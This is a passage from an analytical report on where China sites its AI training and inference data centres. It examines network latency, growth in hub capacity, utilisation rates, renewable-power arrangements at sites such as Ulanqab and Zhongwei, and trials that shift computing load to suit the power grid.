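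Large models also take much longer to compute an answer than the network takes to deliver it. 刘, 杨 and 李 calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip needs about 21 ms per token, nearly all of it to read the parameters from memory. If the model generates 500 reasoning tokens before it replies, the user waits more than ten seconds. Running it in Qingyang instead of Shanghai adds 24 ms for the round trip, about the time it takes to generate one more token.

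Agents, which call a model many times and use tools between the calls, cross the network more often. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, add up the total delay as follows:

Total delay = user to service node + (number of rounds × delay per round between service node and chips) + queue + computing time

The service node is the machine near the user that receives the request and manages the work. Fifty rounds of communication between Shanghai and Qingyang would add 1.2 seconds of network delay. If the model writes 200 tokens in each round, the computing takes 210 seconds, so the delay adds only about 0.6 percent. Distance matters more for short, frequent tasks, such as completing code as a programmer types.

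A conversation is harder to move once it has started. The chips store intermediate results for all the text so far, and a new data centre would have to process that text again. An operator can assign a user to a western site from the start, but switching sites whenever power gets cheaper elsewhere would waste computing. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) reports that always sending requests to the data centre with the cleanest power overloads that centre, so it produces each token more slowly.

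### Trading, vehicles and voice

A few tasks need nearby machines. High-frequency traders compete over microseconds, and 100 km of fibre adds half a millisecond each way. A car at 100 km per hour travels 1.4 metres during a 50 ms delay, but the larger danger is that the connection may fail. The computer that decides when to brake therefore belongs in the car, although the model it runs can be trained anywhere.

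Voice can tolerate more distance than the work it is usually grouped with. Huanqiu's *算力服务加速迈向全球* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a toy in Singapore sent a spoken request for a fairy tale to a data centre in Shantou, on the Guangdong coast. The software there responded within 0.1 seconds, and the toy received the story within about a second. Singapore is about 2,800 km from Shantou, nearly twice as far as Guangzhou is from Qingyang. Light covers that distance both ways in under 30 ms, so most of the second must have gone on recognising speech and producing the answer. However, this was a supplier's demonstration, and a live conversation needs faster replies than a request for a story.

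### Testing the rule "training west, inference east"

Wang Chaoyang expects China to train AI in large western bases and run inference in the east, near its users. He says small groups of chips once stayed near the coast, while clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have moved inland to places such as Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia (Caixin Global, *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse*, 2026). ASPI similarly argues that the users and the data they need immediately are mostly in the east, and that processing this data in western centres would slow responses.

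Wang is well placed to know where companies build, but his main example, Ulanqab, doesn't show that inference has to stay in the east. Ulanqab is 350 km from Beijing, with a delay of 4 ms, so data centres there are close enough to handle almost any chat request from the capital. The local government plans for both training and inference. ASPI gives no measurements of delay, and for chat the figures above contradict its argument.

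Data centres in Qingyang already do both training and inference. 陈 reports that several AI companies have moved part of their training there, and that China Mobile's first building on the site houses what the company calls the country's first inference cluster of 10,000 Chinese-made chips. During the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, a cluster in Qingyang handled billions of image requests for a virtual try-on feature in the photo app Meitu, according to China Daily.

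Tian and Jiang's *When power meets computing* describes data centres in Qingyang that process requests from users overseas, and a Beijing company there that sells foreign clients access to AI models. China Daily reports that servers in the north-west handle requests for businesses in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. A user 10,000 km away waits at least 100 ms for the round trip. If these customers accept that delay, the 24 ms between Shanghai and Qingyang can't be the reason ordinary chat stays in the east.

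None of these reports gives the number of requests from overseas or the time users wait, and much of the information comes from local officials and companies with capacity to sell. 陈 reports that Qingyang provides inference nodes for a large internet company's business in South-East Asia, but describes the arrangement as training in the west and inference abroad, so the chips running the inference may not be in Qingyang. The evidence shows that inference in the west is possible and that companies pay for it, but not that it is common.

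Chongqing is planning on the same basis. Its June 2026 plan calls for low-cost "token factories", centres that run trained models and sell their output, at the computing base in Xinjiang.

### What else keeps inference in the east

Rules about where data is kept can matter more than network delay. 刘, 杨 and 李 point out that finance and government often require data to stay local. Many companies also keep their databases and ordinary software in eastern data centres, and an AI system that constantly queries them is simpler to run in the same place. China Daily lists e-commerce, online gaming and web access among the services that have to stay in the east.

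Staff are another constraint. An official in Hami told China Daily that the equipment had arrived but not the people with the skills to run it and sell its services. Inference needs more of these people than training does, because it serves many customers at all hours.

The savings on electricity may also be too small to justify the trouble. According to chinapolicy, Liu Zhi of Tsinghua University's Energy Internet Research Institute says the teams running computing at the largest companies see no reason to take risks for savings that are tiny compared with revenue. Inference can also use older chips and smaller sites, which the east already has. Companies can add inference capacity a few megawatts at a time, whereas for training they often have to go west to find several hundred megawatts in one place.

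### What a growing share of inference means for siting

Inference probably already accounts for more than half of China's AI computing, although no published figure gives its share of the electricity. Inference chips made up 57.6 percent of the AI accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in 2024, compared with 33 percent for training chips, according to the market-research company IDC, cited in Gasgoo's *End of Training "Arms Race," Key to AI Victory Shifts to Inference Chips*. IDC (2026) expects inference to exceed 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2027. McKinsey, cited by 刘, 杨 and 李, forecasts a lower share worldwide, rising from 47 percent in 2025 to about 60 percent in 2030.

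In November 2026 a Chinese government research institute announced that inference had used more data than training for the first time, according to TMTPost's *最新报告显示中国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). The institute counted more than 175 trillion tokens a day in June, which may need fairly little electricity. If a chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1 kilowatt, and the chip serves 30 users at once at 21 ms per token, each token takes about 0.7 joules. At that rate, 175 trillion tokens a day would use 12 TWh a year, a third of what one UHV line should deliver. Larger models would use more, and the count may leave out much of companies' internal use.

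The effect on siting depends on how much inference has to stay near its users. Suppose AI uses half of the 800 TWh forecast for computing in 2030, and inference takes 70 percent of that, or 280 TWh. Keeping a quarter of the inference in the east would require 70 TWh there, about two UHV lines' worth, while keeping three-quarters would require 210 TWh, or nearly six lines' worth. If delay were the only constraint, the lower share would be more plausible, because most chat, agent and batch work can tolerate the distance. But data rules and companies' existing systems could push the share much higher.

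Growth in inference also favours some western sites over others. Ulanqab and Qingyang can serve the big eastern cities within the official limit, while Hami, with its present network, is better suited to training and batch work.

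## Has computing moved west, and does it use the spare power?

AI computing has gathered in the eight hubs, but only four of them are the western and northern regions with power to spare. At the end of June 2026 the hubs had 2,140 exaflops of AI computing capacity, 54.2 percent more than six months earlier and almost 90 percent of the national total, Xinhua's Russian-language service reported in September. (An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.)

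In early 2025 the hubs' total was 215.5 exaflops, of which 80.8 percent, or 174 exaflops, was for AI, according to People's Daily. Part of the apparent twelvefold rise in AI capacity since then is probably due to a change of measure. The 2026 figures count calculations on 16-bit numbers, which chips do at least twice as fast as 32-bit ones, while the early figure has no stated precision. The table therefore starts in August 2025, with totals from CGTN (2025) and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The hubs' figure for the end of 2025 is worked back from the 54.2 percent growth.

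| Date | National AI capacity (exaflops) | Eight hubs (exaflops) | Hubs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 780 | 620 | 79% |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1,390 | 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 2,400 | 2,140 | almost 90% |

The government's 2024 action plan for data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a target for the hub regions to take at least 60 percent of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. On the figures in the table, they took about nine-tenths of the growth between August 2025 and June 2026. The industry ministry's national total for June is lower, at 2,185 exaflops, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). The hubs' 2,140 exaflops would be 98 percent of that, but the two totals come from different agencies that evidently count differently.

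Meeting the target doesn't require any move west, because a new data centre in the Yangtze delta or Guangdong counts too.

### How much of it is in the west

The published hub totals don't separate west from east, but some places report their own figures. Guizhou has 176 exaflops, over 98 percent of it for AI, according to the provincial broadcaster's *智算涌流，聚数成势！* (2026). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 exaflops, 96 percent of it for AI (Lian, 2026). Together they hold about 14 percent of the hubs' AI capacity. The western share must be higher, since Gansu, Ningxia and the rest of Inner Mongolia also have large sites.

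Guizhou alone has twice as much computing capacity as Beijing. Beijing's capacity reached 82 exaflops in mid-2026, according to the municipal government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026). But the east as a whole still seems to be ahead. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) lists Hebei, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing among the leading regions for overall computing capacity, and none of them is in the west.

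Much of the movement has been to the windy, coal-rich areas around Beijing. Datong is an old coal city in Shanxi, outside the eight hubs. Computing there used more than 6 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 40 percent more than the year before and more than the city's coal industry used, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. In Zhangjiakou, part of the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, data centres use nearly 30 percent of the city's electricity. Both cities, like Ulanqab, are close enough to serve Beijing.

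AI computing in the hubs still uses a modest amount of electricity. Guizhou's capacity comes from about 420,000 AI chips. At 1 kilowatt each, including servers and cooling, they would use 3.7 TWh a year if they ran constantly, a tenth of what one UHV line should deliver. If the other hubs' chips are similar, AI computing in all eight hubs would use about 46 TWh a year, or 1.25 times what one line should deliver. Chinese data centres used 170 TWh in 2025 according to chinapolicy, or 196 TWh according to Zhao and colleagues, so most of their electricity must still go to ordinary computing.

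### Full racks and idle chips

ASPI reports utilisation as low as 20 to 30 percent at some western data centres. Yue Hao, the State Grid engineer, says north-western centres reach only 30 percent of their planned load by their fifth year. The industry ministry puts national utilisation at 71.4 percent in June 2026. These figures can all be right, because they cover different groups of data centres and Yue's compares load with what was planned.

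The ministry's figure measures rack occupancy, the share of racks that contain servers. Yue's measures electrical load, the power a centre draws compared with what its planners expected. If a centre planned for 100 MW has filled 70 percent of its racks, and the servers draw half their rated power on average, its load is 35 MW. Chip use, the share of the chips' computing ability that does useful work, can be lower still, because an idle server still draws power. ASPI doesn't define its figure, but compares it with the official goal of 60 percent, which is for rack occupancy.

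ASPI blames local governments for much of the empty space. They offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to attract data centres, and provinces copied one another. Shaanxi, which isn't a hub, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Eastern cities then competed for customers. Beijing and Shanghai gave companies more generous computing vouchers than many western places could. Weak fibre networks also made the western sites harder to sell.

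This account is consistent with *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. CAICT found that some AI centres are used much more heavily than others, and singled out those led by local governments or state investment platforms as needing improvement. It also found that training a large general model takes a cluster of at least ten thousand advanced chips. A small centre can still adapt models or run inference, but it needs software and staff to win that business.

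Guizhou, ASPI's main example of failure, is a less clear case. ASPI reports that the province has made no profit from its data centres. The provincial broadcaster reports 82.4 billion yuan of revenue from computing services in 2025, with more than 90 percent of users outside the province, but the data centres could earn that much and still make no profit. The revenue also works out to nearly 200,000 yuan for each AI chip the province had in mid-2026. That is more than a year's rent for most such chips, so the total probably includes a lot of ordinary cloud business that companies book in Guizhou.

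The government responded before the latest boom with the 2024 plan, which set a goal of 60 percent rack occupancy nationwide by the end of 2025. The plan ruled out new clusters and large data centres, though only "in principle", in cities where data centres had been open for at least a year and occupancy was below 50 percent. It also directed regions to scrap their own electricity discounts for energy-hungry industries. From November 2025, however, data centres that used Chinese chips could get subsidies of up to half their electricity costs. ASPI takes the subsidies as a sign of weak demand, but they also offset the cost of the extra power that less efficient chips need.

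### Has demand filled the gap?

National occupancy is now well above the goal, even though AI capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March, more than a thousand times as many as in early 2024. A local official in Hami said in May that three clients were competing for one company's computing power, according to a Xinhua report carried by China Daily. Caixin Global reports a structural shortage of advanced chips.

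Advanced chips can be scarce while buildings stand empty, and officials described this mix of surplus and scarcity in 2025. The 71.4 percent average includes the busy east and doesn't cover chip use. Zhao and colleagues report that some centres reach 80 percent utilisation immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20 percent for years. Demand has probably filled the western sites that have modern chips and good fibre, but there is much less reason to think it has filled the small centres that local governments built around older chips.

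A national monitoring platform may provide better data, but computing capacity is growing faster than the platform's coverage. The platform covered 1,370 exaflops in March 2026, about 72 percent of national capacity (CGTN, 2026). By the end of July it covered 1,450 of 2,450 exaflops, or 59 percent, based on figures in National Business Daily's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026).

Developers may also be about to overbuild again. Ulanqab has signed contracts for more than 5 million standard racks, according to Zhao and colleagues. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so 5 million would draw 12.5 GW at full load, or 110 TWh a year. That is more than half of the electricity all China's data centres used in 2025, and many of the racks will surely never be built.

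### What counts as renewable power

New data centres at the hubs can meet the 80 percent renewable rule in three ways. The first is to buy green certificates, each of which proves that a plant somewhere generated 1,000 kWh of renewable electricity, and keep using whatever the local grid supplies. The second is a green-power contract, which combines certificates with electricity from a particular plant, delivered over the public grid. The third is a direct connection to a power plant, which bypasses the public grid.

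Only the direct connection ties the data centre physically to the plant, and even then the centre usually needs the grid at night or in calm weather. The 80 percent is a share of electricity used over a period, so a centre can meet it while running on coal power for many hours. Contracts can still help pay for new wind and solar plants, but certificates from plants that would have run anyway change very little.

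The reported shares of green electricity are high at the best sites. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026) gives a share above 85 percent for the Horinger cluster near Hohhot. The cloud park at Zhongwei in Ningxia got more than 65 percent of its electricity from green sources by 2025. But renewables supplied only about a tenth of the power for AI data centres overall in 2023, according to The Next Web's *China wants its green power wired straight into the data centre* (2026).

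A cable to a wind farm doesn't guarantee cheap power either. An underwater data centre off Shanghai is wired to an offshore wind farm but buys its green power through State Grid at about 0.75 yuan per kWh, more than double the cost of direct supply, according to Caixin Global. In Inner Mongolia green power costs about 0.35 yuan, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The difference of 0.40 yuan is close to the lower of the two price gaps implied by Alibaba Cloud's estimate of 5 billion yuan a year, so that estimate may be less unusual than it appears from wholesale prices.

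### Two bases in the desert

The data-centre company Centrin Data opened a computing base in Ulanqab in July 2025 with its own wind, solar and battery station. The station is rated at 300 MW and supplies 848 GWh a year, about 40 percent of the 2.1 TWh the base is expected to use when full. Green power bought on the market covers part of the remaining demand, and the public grid supplies the rest.

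At 2.1 TWh a year, the base draws 240 MW on average. The station's output can exceed that by only 60 MW, so a full base would use nearly everything the station generates. To reach 80 percent renewable power, the base needs 1.68 TWh a year from renewable sources, and must buy about 0.83 TWh of that through contracts or certificates.

At Zhongwei, a solar farm and a wind farm from the state power company China Datang should together generate 4.3 TWh a year, nearly twice the 2.29 TWh the cloud base is expected to use. The 500 MW solar farm began full operation in May 2026, with four dedicated lines to the data centres, and should generate about 0.97 TWh a year. The 1.5 GW wind farm was due to follow by September, according to The Next Web, or by late 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues.

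The base's average load is 261 MW. Once the wind farm is running, the plants could generate several times that on a sunny, windy noon and nothing on a still night. Covering fourteen hours without sun or wind would take about 3.7 GWh of storage, equal to 4 percent of all the storage on Xinjiang's grid. If the plants met 70 percent of the base's needs hour by hour, the base would use 1.6 TWh of their output and still need 0.7 TWh from elsewhere. The other 2.7 TWh the plants generated would have to be sent to the grid or wasted, so a project meant to absorb renewable power would produce a surplus larger than the amount it used.

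Investors were more enthusiastic than the facts warranted. Shares in Datang International, which had invested in power generation, rose more than 130 percent in a month. The company issued eight risk notices and said it had no projects in operation that combined computing and power.

### Moving the work to suit the grid

A data centre can use more wind and solar power if it changes when or where it computes. Centrin's Ulanqab base runs AI training at midday, when solar output peaks, and data backup at night, when the wind is strong. This makes more than 30 percent of the base's capacity flexible, according to chinapolicy. Thirty percent of the average load is about 72 MW. The base's own power station rarely produces much more than the base needs when full, so the main benefit is probably being able to buy grid power when it is cheap.

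Other tests have moved work between provinces. On 3 December 2025, State Grid Shanghai and China Telecom simulated a local power peak and shifted AI tasks to Fujian. Wang (2025), in *State Grid and China Telecom successfully transfer computing power across provinces*, reports that the system ran automatically from the grid's instruction to the transfer. According to Zhao and colleagues, it picked language-model and video-recognition tasks on 104 AI processors and moved them within three minutes without interrupting the service.

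In a test, moving computing work from Shanghai to Fujian cut Shanghai's load by 50 kilowatts, about what 25 electric kettles use. State Grid expects a cut of several megawatts if the whole Lingang computing area takes part. Fujian is also on the coast, and its load presumably rose as Shanghai's fell, so the test showed a way to relieve a local peak more than to use wind power from the west.

In a May 2026 test, China Telecom sent computing work from Lingang in Shanghai to Karamay in Xinjiang, more than 4,000 km away, and the Lingang site's load fell by 75 percent. Caixin Global reports that such transfers are still largely experimental. They also need free chips at the receiving site, and a company short of advanced chips is unlikely to leave them idle in Xinjiang until there is spare wind power.

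### The action plan and the "impossible triangle"

The government wants to make this kind of flexibility routine. The *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), issued by the National Development and Reform Commission and three other agencies, became public in May. It has 29 tasks, according to Xinhua, and aims for a large increase in the clean power available to AI computing by 2030. Electricity prices are to guide when and where data centres work, and new centres are to sign multi-year green-power contracts. Pilot projects will pair AI sites of a gigawatt or more with dedicated energy systems.

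Yue Hao describes the difficulty as an "impossible triangle" in which data centres want electricity that is secure, green and cheap, but improving one of these makes another worse. Wind and solar power straight from the plant can be green and cheap, but it stops when the weather changes. Batteries and backup plants make it secure but add to the cost. A coal-heavy grid can be secure and cheap, but not green.

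Hydropower in the south-west can come close to all three in a wet year, so "impossible" is too strong. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI. On Epoch AI's estimates, the 221 MW VNET campus in Ulanqab costs about $240,000 an hour when spread over four years. At 0.35 yuan per kWh, its electricity costs about $11,000 an hour. Paying 50 percent more for secure green power would raise the total by just over 2 percent.

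Flexibility rarely pays because, on the same figures, pausing the campus for an hour saves at most $11,000 of electricity and idles $240,000 worth of equipment. Yue says the income from helping the grid or using off-peak power seldom covers the risk to reliability, and operators who try it do so mainly for environmental and social reporting. Liu Zhi of Tsinghua University adds that the energy teams at the largest companies have no authority to move computing work.

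Companies that rent out space and power without owning the chips have more reason to care about electricity prices, but their customers decide when the chips run. Wang Chunhui, a professor at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, says local rules on off-peak prices and payments for grid services are still unclear, so these companies can't be sure of a return on the equipment they would need. Changing when chips run costs least at half-empty centres, where chips would be idle for part of the day anyway, and costs more as those centres fill up.

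A battery avoids the problem by letting the chips keep running while the centre draws less from the grid. In Shanghai, where peak electricity can cost 4.6 times the off-peak price, the AI company SenseTime has connected an 18 MW storage station to its Lingang data centre. The company uses software to predict demand and decide when to release the stored power, and says the system has cut its annual electricity costs by 7 percent.
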